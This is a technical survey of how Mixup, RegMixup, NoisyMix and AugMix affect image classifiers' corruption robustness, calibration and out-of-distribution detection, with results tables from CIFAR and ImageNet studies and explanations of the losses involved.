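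As *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out, a network trained with mixup almost never sees an unblended image, because $\lambda$ is almost never exactly 0 or 1. Its confidence on clean images is therefore an extrapolation. It could in principle learn to judge the proportions of a blend and give 100% when it sees only one picture. But if it carried 75% confidence over from blended images to clean ones and got 95% of the clean ones right, it would be underconfident by 20 points.

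In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested whether Mixup's calibration benefit comes from blending the images or the labels. They blended images as usual but gave each blend the full label of whichever image had the larger share. The benefit did not appear, so blending the labels is essential to it.

The parameter $\alpha$ of the Beta distribution controls how strongly mixup blends images. For two images of different classes, the larger label weight averages 90% at $\alpha=0.2$, 84% at $\alpha=0.4$ and 75% at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=20$ nearly every blend is close to half and half, and the average is 56%.

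### Better on corrupted images, worse on clean ones

Suppose an ordinary network has 98% confidence and 95% accuracy on clean images, and 93% confidence and 75% accuracy on corrupted ones. Lowering its confidence by 15 points on both reduces overconfidence on corrupted images from 18 points to 3, but turns 3 points of overconfidence on clean images into 12 points of underconfidence.

Hu and colleagues found this reversal on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network. The table also includes NoisyMix (a stronger relative of Mixup) and a gradient penalty that they added to both methods.

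| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean ECE (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.74 | 3.34 | 75.45 | 17.56 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 95.60 | 14.03 | 79.25 | 12.44 |
| Mixup, α = 1, with penalty | 96.04 | 7.54 | 80.75 | 7.25 |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 95.69 | 2.52 | 76.97 | 10.14 |
| NoisyMix, α = 1 | 95.64 | 20.23 | 91.47 | 20.76 |
| NoisyMix, α = 1, with penalty | 95.73 | 8.49 | 91.72 | 7.77 |
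| NoisyMix, α = 0.2 | 95.59 | 4.48 | 91.49 | 4.17 |

Standard Mixup quadrupled the ECE on clean images and reduced it by about 5 points on corrupted ones, a smaller reduction than in the invented example. ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but not their direction, so the remaining 12.44% could be overconfidence on badly damaged images, underconfidence on mildly damaged ones, or some of each.

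Hendrycks and colleagues found the same reversal when they used a wider network and measured RMS calibration error. On CIFAR-10, Mixup raised this error from 6.4% to 12.5% on clean images but lowered it from 22.7% to 12.1% on corrupted ones.

On CIFAR-100, ordinary networks classify only about 80% of clean images correctly, so confidence can fall further before it drops below accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Mixup reduced calibration error on clean images from 14.6% to 10.5%, but Hu and colleagues found that Mixup with $\alpha=1$ had an ECE of about 15%, compared with 10% for the baseline. The temperatures that Pinto and colleagues fitted to Mixup networks with $\alpha=0.3$ agree better with the first result. They were 0.73 and 0.82 on CIFAR-10, where the networks were underconfident, and 1.09 and 1.21 on CIFAR-100, where they were slightly overconfident.

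NoisyMix, from Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2024), blends the network's internal features as well as the labels. It also injects noise and trains the network to keep its predictions stable when its input is perturbed. Its accuracy on corrupted images is 16 points above the baseline's, though training on noise may account for part of that, since CIFAR-10-C includes three kinds of noise. At $\alpha=1$ its calibration was worse than the baseline's on both clean and corrupted images. On a different network, a WideResNet, it lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 17.95% to 10.97% but still raised the clean ECE from 3.24% to 10.67%.

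#### The gradient penalty

Hu and colleagues' remedy comes from distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. The robust version minimises the worst average loss on any distribution $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training data $P_n$:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how far one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Searching over all those distributions is impractical. But if the points can move only a little, the loss rises by roughly the distance moved times the slope of the loss. Hu and colleagues therefore minimise

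$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\rho\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\big\|_*^{q}\right)^{1/q}$$

where the $(x_i,y_i)$ are the blended examples. The second term penalises a network whose loss changes sharply when an image changes slightly.

At $\alpha=1$ the penalty roughly halved Mixup's clean ECE and reduced NoisyMix's from 20.23% to 8.49%, with almost no change in accuracy on corrupted images. But on the WideResNet, Mixup with the penalty still had a clean ECE of 12.12%, almost four times the baseline's.

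It is less clear why the penalty helps. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the worst-case loss, but this bound does not directly address calibration. Raising the weight $\rho$ fifty-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.005, moved Mixup's clean ECE only between 5.8% and 7.5%, with no steady trend. At $\alpha=0.2$, the penalty improved Mixup's clean ECE from 2.52% to 1.12% but worsened its ECE on corrupted images from 10.14% to 10.98%, and the pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. These results are consistent with the penalty mainly raising confidence, which helps an underconfident network and hurts an overconfident one.

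Weaker blending may be a simpler fix. Without any penalty, Mixup at $\alpha=0.2$ beat the baseline in every column of the table, although its gain on corrupted images was only 1.5 points. For NoisyMix, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.2 did not reduce accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and gave better calibration than adding the penalty at $\alpha=1$. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by about 2 points on corrupted images and 3 points on clean ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall in NoisyMix's ECE from about 20% to 4%.

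### The dispute over whether Mixup improves calibration

Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to study Mixup's effect on calibration, and they recommended the method wherever uncertainty matters. Mixup improved calibration on several image datasets, including ImageNet, and on three sets of short texts, for which they blended the numerical representations of words. It also reduced overconfidence, which did not return even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

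In their appendix, Thulasidasan and colleagues already report that heavy blending can worsen calibration, a problem Hu and colleagues later studied. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 2.3% with ordinary training, 1.9% with Mixup at $\alpha=0.4$ and 10% at $\alpha=1$. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 4.9%, 3.5% (at $\alpha=0.5$) and 9.1%. Accuracy was almost the same at both strengths, so they recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. They suggest that heavy blending harms calibration partly because a blend of two images can resemble a real image of some class but have a blended label that doesn't match it.

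Blending strength doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration, however. At $\alpha=0.4$ on CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues measured an ECE of 11.4%, while Thulasidasan and colleagues measured 1.9% on a network of nearly the same design. The two teams used different learning-rate schedules, and Thulasidasan and colleagues generally reported results from the epoch that did best on validation data. Either difference might have affected the ECE, so a user can't choose a safe $\alpha$ from published results alone.

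#### A theory of when blending helps

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove that Mixup can help when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, and hurts when it has far fewer. They start with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. An input $x$ with $p$ dimensions is drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on $y\theta^*$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. From $n$ examples, the classifier estimates the centre and its confidence in class 1:

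$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_iy_i, \qquad p_1(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

A longer vector $\hat\theta$ pushes the confidence closer to 0 or 1, and mixup shortens the vector. When the classes are balanced, computing the estimate from blended inputs and labels multiplies $\hat\theta$ by the average of $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$, apart from a small remainder. For a uniform $\lambda$, that average is 2/3.

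Whether a shorter vector is better depends on how much noise the estimate contains. With many dimensions and few examples, noise lengthens $\hat\theta$, and the classifier's log-odds are too large by a factor of about

$$1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\|\theta^*\|^2}\cdot\frac{p}{n}$$

If $\sigma$ and the length of $\theta^*$ are both 1 and there are half as many dimensions as examples, the overconfidence factor is 1.5, and Mixup's factor of 2/3 cancels it exactly. If there are very few dimensions per example, there is no overconfidence to correct, and Mixup makes the log-odds a third too small.

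In experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, Mixup also reduced ECE more in wider and deeper networks, consistent with the theory. But the theorem for large models guarantees only that some mixing distribution helps, not that the popular choice of $\alpha=1$ does. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR has about 11 million parameters for only 50,000 training images, and Mixup with $\alpha=1$ still left it underconfident.

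#### Calibration after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes little compute, so a fair comparison should apply it to both the Mixup network and the ordinarily trained one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, found that after this scaling, Mixup networks are usually worse calibrated than ordinary ones. They call Mixup networks less "calibratable" and attribute this to the penalty that blended labels place on confidence.

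An invented two-class problem shows how this can happen. Networks classify 99% of the easy half of the images correctly and 80% of the hard half. An ordinary network is 99.9% confident on the easy half and 95% confident on the hard half. A temperature of 1.5 changes these confidences to 99.0% and 87.7%, leaving an average gap between confidence and accuracy of just under 4 points. A Mixup network is 82% confident on the easy half and 80% on the hard half. No single temperature can bring its average gap below about 8.5 points, because the two confidences stay close together at every temperature. Temperature scaling can correct confidence that is too low overall, but it can't restore a difference between easy and hard images that training has nearly removed.

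*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) confirms that Mixup can give worse calibration than ordinary training after temperature scaling. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports the opposite for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN when some training labels are wrong. Scaling could not make an ordinary network as well calibrated as a Mixup network, and it barely changed the Mixup network. Mixup's blended labels may suit such data better because the correct answer is less certain.

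Pinto and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to both the Mixup and baseline networks. Mixup had the lower ECE in four of their five comparisons, including ImageNet (1.34% against 1.85%). The exception was a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (7.49% against 3.05%). That result is doubtful because, with another way of binning the predictions, the paper reports the same error of 7.47% before and after scaling, although the fitted temperature of 1.21 should have changed it. The choice of bins also changed the result for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where Mixup did better than the baseline by ordinary ECE (0.59% against 1.38%) but worse with adaptive bins (2.17% against 1.45%).

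Pinto and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to maximise accuracy on held-out data, which gave values that blend images only weakly (0.3 on CIFAR and 0.1 on ImageNet). Their results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if weak blending preserves most of the differences between easy and hard images.

#### Changing the labels or the pairs

Several proposed methods keep Mixup's blending but change how it assigns uncertainty. Wang and colleagues report that their modified training procedure fixes the calibration problem and gives higher accuracy than ordinary Mixup. In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a method called AutoLabel to adjust the labels of augmented images. Hu and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that stronger Mixup can improve clean accuracy but worsen calibration.

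Blending two very different images is more likely to produce a picture with the wrong label, so Bouniot and colleagues adjust the mixing according to how similar the two images are. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that blends and collages look too unlike real photographs for a network to learn much about calibration from them. An approach described in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) instead adds the calibration error of each training batch to the loss, so that training directly discourages the miscalibration that Mixup causes.

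### Mixup and ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which usually improves both accuracy and calibration. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that adding Mixup at $\alpha=1$ raised an ensemble's accuracy but made its calibration worse, though they had expected it to improve both. This happened with all three kinds of ensemble they tried, using a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: four separately trained networks, four networks that share most of their weights (BatchEnsemble), and 20 predictions from a single network with random parts switched off.

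Averaging lowers confidence whenever the members disagree. If three networks give "dog" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 45%, and the third gives "cat" 55%, their confidences in their own predictions average 80%, but the ensemble's confidence in "dog" is 76.7%. This helps when the members are overconfident, but Mixup networks are already underconfident, so averaging moves confidence further below accuracy. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with label smoothing, especially when they spread 20% or more of each label over the other classes, which again suggests that the softened labels are the cause.

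CAMixup switches Mixup on or off for each class. After every pass through the training data, it compares the model's accuracy with its average confidence on held-out images of each class. If accuracy is higher, the class gets no blending in the next pass. On CIFAR-10, easy classes such as cars and ships got Mixup in fewer than 10% of the passes, and cats and dogs in more than 80%. For BatchEnsemble, CAMixup reduced ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary Mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

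The harm was much smaller on ImageNet. BatchEnsemble had an ECE of 2.0% without Mixup, 2.1% with it and 1.5% with CAMixup. An increase of 0.1 points is little reason to avoid Mixup, so the warning in the paper's title is supported mainly by the CIFAR results.

### The cost to detection

Since AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, Mixup harms detection only when it lowers confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Chun and colleagues had found a severe case on CIFAR-100, and Hendrycks and colleagues found a smaller loss on ImageNet, in the same experiment in which Mixup improved robustness:

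| Measure on ImageNet (%) | Baseline | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| mCE (lower is better) | 78.2 | 72.7 |
| Error on ImageNet-C-bar (lower is better) | 61.0 | 55.0 |
| RMS calibration error, clean images (lower is better) | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-C (lower is better) | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-R (lower is better) | 19.7 | 44.6 |
| Detection AUROC (higher is better) | 79.7 | 72.2 |
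| Detection AUPR (higher is better) | 48.6 | 51.3 |

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives more weight to whether the inputs that the detector ranks as most unfamiliar really are unfamiliar. On ImageNet, mixup improved AUPR slightly but lowered AUROC by 7.5 points. The network may have given very low confidence to some unfamiliar images and rather high confidence to others. If so, someone who can inspect only the few most suspicious inputs might lose nothing by using mixup on ImageNet. Both measures fell on the CIFAR datasets, with AUROC dropping from 91.9% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.7% to 71.7% on CIFAR-100.

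The table's RMS calibration error for Mixup on ImageNet-R, 44.6%, suggests overconfidence, the opposite of Mixup's usual effect. The network classified 37.7% of these images correctly, so its average confidence could be at most 37.7 points below its accuracy. CutMix had a similar error, 43.5%. But Pinto and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with Mixup on ImageNet, and in their results Mixup reduced the calibration error on ImageNet-R from 20.5% to 14.7% before temperature scaling. They used a different error formula and perhaps a different mixing strength, but neither obviously explains why Mixup would improve calibration in one study and worsen it so much in the other. The 44.6% figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

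Thulasidasan and colleagues originally reported that Mixup improves detection. In their experiment with a VGG-16 network trained on the ten classes of STL-10, Mixup raised the AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% on unseen ImageNet classes and from 73.3% to 95.9% on Gaussian noise. These results conflict with those on CIFAR and ImageNet, and they come from one network and one training set. In the same table, temperature scaling reduced the AUROC on ImageNet classes from 80.6% to 56.2%, which is surprising because scaling usually changes the order of confidences very little and ODIN improves detection with a large temperature. This makes it harder to know how much to trust the experiment.

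To examine the cause more directly, Pinto and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and made 20 blends of each pair in evenly spaced proportions. They then measured the entropy of the network's predictions, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is high when the network is unsure. An ordinary network had low entropy for every proportion, even for half-and-half blends that show no single object clearly. A network trained with Mixup had fairly high entropy throughout, including for nearly pure photographs. Entropy therefore did not separate heavily blended images from nearly pure ones well for either network.

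### RegMixup

RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on each clean image and adds the Mixup loss on a blended one:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\eta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde x_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and Pinto and colleagues set the weight $\eta$ to 1. The clean images have full labels, so the network learns to be confident on them, which allows much stronger blending. The best $\alpha$ on held-out data was 10 or 20, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for ordinary Mixup.

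At that strength, most blends are nearly half and half. They look like double exposures that fit no single class, and their labels split the probability almost equally between two classes. Training on them explicitly teaches the network to make uncertain predictions on strange images. In the entropy experiment, the network trained with RegMixup made low-entropy predictions on nearly pure photographs and high-entropy predictions on everything in between.

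The results below are averages over five runs of a large WideResNet. ECE was measured on clean images after temperature scaling. The three AUROC columns use the other CIFAR dataset, house numbers (SVHN) and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar images.

| Trained on | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC, other CIFAR (%) | AUROC, SVHN (%) | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
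| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 96.14 | 76.60 | 1.26 | 88.61 | 96.00 | 86.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 97.01 | 81.68 | 0.94 | 83.17 | 87.53 | 84.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | RegMixup | 97.46 | 83.13 | 0.62 | 89.63 | 96.72 | 90.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 81.58 | 52.54 | 3.88 | 81.06 | 79.68 | 80.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 82.60 | 56.99 | 1.16 | 78.37 | 78.68 | 80.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | RegMixup | 83.25 | 59.44 | 1.65 | 81.27 | 89.32 | 83.13 |

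RegMixup improved on the baseline in every column, so on this network one augmentation improved robustness, calibration and detection together. Some gains were very small. The AUROC of a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 images rose by only 0.2 points, and Pinto and colleagues do not report the spread between runs. Calibration on corrupted images is the main exception to these improvements. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, RegMixup's ECE after scaling was 12.6%, slightly above the baseline's 12.3%, while ordinary Mixup's was 10.2%.

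RegMixup also improved accuracy on images without artificial corruptions. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs, it reached 88.1%, compared with 84.8% for the baseline and 85.9% for AugMix. AugMix was far ahead on CIFAR-10-C, at 90.0%. On ImageNet, RegMixup raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.6% to 77.7% and its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.4% to 39.8%. Its AUROC on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult unfamiliar images, rose from 56.0% to 57.1%, still close to guessing. The ImageNet tests did not include ImageNet-C. Training with RegMixup took about 1.5 times as long as training the baseline.

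For the detection comparison, Pinto and colleagues tried several scores and used the best one for each training method. Most networks, including RegMixup's, used a score based on the sum of the exponentiated logits, while Mixup used entropy because the logit-based score made its detection worse. This showed each method at its best, but it means the table compares pairs of training method and score. Krumpl and colleagues later tested Mixup, RegMixup and NoisyMix on ImageNet with the same 21 detectors for each.

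Adding a loss on clean images does not help every blending method. When Pinto and colleagues replaced Mixup with CutMix in the formula, the result was worse than plain CutMix in most tests. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images stayed at about 71%, below the baseline's 76.6%, and the AUROC on house numbers fell from plain CutMix's 92.3% to 89.5%. Plain CutMix was also below the baseline's 96.0% on house numbers, although it was the best detection method in Chun and colleagues' comparison.

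## AugMix: many mild distortions and a consistency loss

Like Mixup, AugMix blends pictures, but it blends versions of the same photograph, so the label never changes. It also adds a loss term that penalises the network for giving different predictions on the clean and distorted versions. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues more than halved the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and improved calibration, but they did not measure OOD detection. The later *PixMix* experiments tested AugMix without its extra loss term, and OOD detection got worse on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100.

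### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses nine simple distortions, which Mintun and colleagues later combined into 512 subsets. Five change the picture's geometry by rotating it, or by shifting or shearing it along either axis. The other four change its colours. Posterising reduces the number of shades, solarising inverts the bright pixels, and autocontrast and equalisation both spread out the range of brightness. AugMix picks a new random strength each time it applies a distortion, so one rotation might be 2° and the next −15°.

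Given a photograph $x$ of a dog, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws three weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution. This makes every set of three positive weights that sum to 1 equally likely.
2. It builds three chains of distortions. For each chain it picks three distortions at random, then keeps the first one, the first two or all three, with equal probability.
3. It applies each chain $c_i$ to a fresh copy of the photograph and adds up the results, using the weights.
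4. It draws a number $m$ from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and blends the sum with the original photograph.

The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200, the three chains change it to 180, 60 and 120, and the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 138. If $m$ is 0.6, the final brightness is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 138, or about 175.

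Applying many distortions in a row gives varied images, but the picture soon stops looking like a dog. AugMix blends the outputs of three short chains with the untouched photograph to prevent this. The chains use six distortions in total on average and nine at most, and the photograph makes up half of the final image on average. The dog therefore usually stays recognisable even if one chain has ruined its copy.

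### The consistency loss

For each photograph, the program makes two AugMix versions and runs the network on all three images. Let $p_0$ be the predicted probabilities for the clean photograph, $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the two distorted versions, and $M$ the average of the three. The training loss is

$$-\log p_0(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac13\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M)$$

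JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$ was 12, a value that *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) reused for other network designs. The first term uses the label and only the clean photograph, so the distorted versions affect training only through the JS term.

If a classifier with two classes, dog and cat, gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the clean photograph, 80% on the first distorted version and 40% on the second, then their average $M$ is 70% dog and 30% cat.

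| Image | Dog | Cat | KL from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 10% | 0.116 |
| First distorted version | 80% | 20% | 0.026 |
| Second distorted version | 40% | 60% | 0.192 |

The last column averages 0.111, which becomes 1.34 after multiplying by 12. The classification loss is only $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$, so nearly all of this network's loss comes from the disagreement.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that if someone draws a class at random from one of the three predictions, the divergence measures how much information that class gives, on average, about which prediction it came from. Because there are only three predictions, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 3$, or about 1.10. An ordinary KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit, so with it a single badly distorted image could dominate the loss.

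The example also suggests how the term might improve calibration. If the network lowered its confidence on the clean dog from 90% to 70% and left the other two predictions unchanged, the total loss would fall from 1.44 to 1.11. High confidence on the clean image keeps the loss low only if the network also recognises the distorted ones.

### Whole labels

Mixup's blended labels discourage full confidence even on easy images. AugMix keeps the full label for the clean dog image, and its loss does not penalise a network for being almost certain when it recognises the dog in all three versions.

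In the AugMix experiments on clean CIFAR-10 images, Mixup, which blends labels, raised the average RMS calibration error from 5.7% to 13.9%, while AugMix lowered it to 3.6%. Results for NoisyMix also hint that blending labels causes the higher error. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that NoisyMix, which combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noisy blending of features, ranks first for corrupted CIFAR images on the public leaderboard RobustBench. But NoisyMix also blends labels, and with strong blending Hu and colleagues measured an ECE of about 20% on clean images.

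*InstructMixup* (2026), which edits patches of an image and keeps its original label, reached an ECE of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, the lowest in its comparison. The paper attributes this to the unblended label, because the network never trains on a soft target that conflicts with the image. None of these comparisons changes only the labels, so they support the explanation but can't separate the effect of the labels from the effects of other changes.

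### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues trained an all-convolutional network, a DenseNet, a WideResNet and a ResNeXt on CIFAR, using the same AugMix settings for each. The table gives averages over the four networks. For AutoAugment, they removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions. Adversarial training means training on images deliberately altered to fool the network.

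| Training | Clean error, CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10-C (%) | Flip probability, CIFAR-10-P (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 | 23.0 | 4.3 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 52.5 | 17.4 | 4.3 |
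| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 | 8.5 | 1.6 |

AugMix was best in every column except clean error, where it was within 0.2 points of the best. It greatly reduced error on corrupted images for all four networks, to between 10.9% and 15.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and it did so for every corruption at every severity. Adversarial training also made predictions steadier from frame to frame, but it tripled the clean error.

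The calibration gain on clean images was less uniform. The ResNeXt had an RMS calibration error of 3.0% with and without AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues did not compare AugMix with temperature scaling, which might have matched the average improvement of about 2 points. The drop from 23.0% to 8.5% on corrupted images would be harder to match with temperature scaling.

On ImageNet, AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, its mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. AugMix trained for 180 passes through the data, which may have given it some advantage over methods with shorter training. Changing the number of chains, their length and the blending made little difference to mCE, so the result doesn't depend on careful tuning.

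The gains on individual corruptions fit Mintun and colleagues' argument about similarity. Corruption error fell most on contrast, from 79% to 58%, and motion blur, from 84% to 66%. AugMix leaves out the contrast operation, but autocontrast and equalisation also change contrast, and overlaid shifted copies of an image resemble motion blur.

Mintun and colleagues then tested AugMix on their less similar corruptions. Its advantage over the baseline shrank from 15.9 to 11.1 points on CIFAR-10 and from 8.9 to 5.3 points on ImageNet. On some corruptions the advantage disappeared. With brown noise on CIFAR-10, for example, AugMix had 27.8% error and the baseline had 27.2%. The headline figures therefore overstate how well AugMix handles unknown corruptions, although well over half of the gain remains.

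### What variety, mixing and the consistency loss add

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a WideResNet with parts of the method left out. In the second row of this table, each image goes through one random chain of distortions, with no blending.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
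| Mixed chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed chains, consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random distortions account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points that AugMix gains on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing adds 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 with it. The consistency loss contributes least, adding 2.3 points without mixing and 1.9 with it. On CIFAR-100-C, mixing and the consistency loss instead reinforce each other, and the loss contributes 2.8 points without mixing and 3.9 with it.

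Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on fixed subsets of AugMix's distortions, without the consistency loss. They found that about 1,000 random distortions worked as well as the roughly 5 million that a normal training run generates. When they chose the distortions most similar to the test corruptions, about 100 were enough to beat full AugMix by about a point. Choosing the least similar ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Variety seems to help mainly because a broad set of distortions is likely to include some that resemble the test corruptions.

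The loss works better when it compares the clean photograph with two distorted versions rather than one, and a third adds little. With two, the network has to process three images for each training example. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) describes an alternative that needs less computation. It drops the loss and combines two AugMix images from different photographs, using a version of Mixup that takes account of the important regions in each picture. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this gave 2.3 points less error on corrupted images than AugMix with its loss, and almost 4 points less on clean ones.

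That result is slightly surprising, because Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding ordinary Mixup to AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suspected that too much mixing produces images that no longer look like their labelled class. A blend that preserves the important regions may avoid this, although the two experiments also used different networks and datasets.

Other combinations do help. Training on AugMix images together with images repainted in the style of artworks lowered the ImageNet mCE to 64.9%, but raised the clean error to 25.2%. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) still treats AugMix as a strong baseline for corruption robustness, and reports further gains from combining it with a loss that encourages clear margins between classes and stable predictions.

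### Sensitivity to fine patterns

One explanation for poor robustness is that networks rely on fine patterns that correlate with a class in the training photographs but have little to do with the object. Hendrycks and colleagues tested for this by measuring Fourier sensitivity. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad bands of light and dark, and high-frequency waves are fine stripes that can alternate from one pixel to the next. The test adds a single wave to every CIFAR-10 test image, records the error rate, and repeats this for each wave in a 32×32 grid. The 1,024 error rates form a heat map with the low frequencies in the centre.

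The baseline WideResNet was robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its error exceeded 80% on high-frequency ones, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Training with Cutout did not fix this weakness. With AugMix, the network remained robust at low frequencies and was far more robust at middle and high ones, although none of AugMix's distortions adds waves or noise.

Mintun and colleagues' set of ImageNet corruptions includes a similar test, which covers each picture with a single wave. AugMix lowered the error on this test from 79.0% to 67.4%, which is still high.

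### Detection with the consistency loss left out

In the *PixMix* experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a wider WideResNet with AugMix and measured detection along with the other properties. They left out the consistency loss "for fairness", because it needs at least three times the memory for each batch.

| Measure (%) | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, AugMix without the loss | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, AugMix without the loss |
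|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 4.4 | 4.3 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| Error on corrupted images (C) | 26.4 | 12.4 | 50.0 | 35.4 |
| Error under attack | 91.3 | 86.8 | 96.8 | 95.6 |
| RMS calibration error, clean images | 6.4 | 5.1 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| RMS calibration error, corrupted images (C) | 22.7 | 9.4 | 31.2 | 18.8 |
| Detection AUROC (higher is better) | 91.9 | 89.2 | 77.7 | 84.9 |
| Detection AUPR (higher is better) | 70.9 | 61.5 | 35.4 | 53.8 |

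On CIFAR-100, even this reduced version of AugMix improved on the baseline in every measure. The same paper also found improvement on every measure for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, AugMix improved everything except detection. The two detection metrics agree on both CIFAR datasets, so the choice of metric is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The cause of the 2.7-point drop in AUROC on CIFAR-10 is unclear, because the figure is an average over seven unfamiliar sets and the paper does not list AugMix's results for each set. Noise images could be responsible, as they were for Cutout's poor average in Chun and colleagues' comparison. The drop is also weaker evidence than the 7.2-point rise on CIFAR-100, because it is smaller and the results cover one network design with no reported spread between runs.

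In these experiments, the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 22.7% to 9.4% without the consistency loss, about as much as it fell with the loss in the original paper. The varied images therefore seem to account for most of the calibration gain on CIFAR-10. The pressure towards lower confidence in the dog-and-cat example may still add something, but the original ablation covers only error rates, so it can't show how much.

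#### Whether the comparison is fair

Leaving out the loss makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because the test then compares ways of altering images that require similar amounts of computation. With the loss, AugMix processes three images for each one that Cutout or Mixup uses, and those methods could use the same computation for longer training or a consistency loss of their own. Many people also use AugMix without the loss. The instructions for the AugMix code, copied on Ecosyste.ms, describe an option to turn the loss off for faster training at slightly lower performance, and MosaicML omits it from its training library because of the extra computation.

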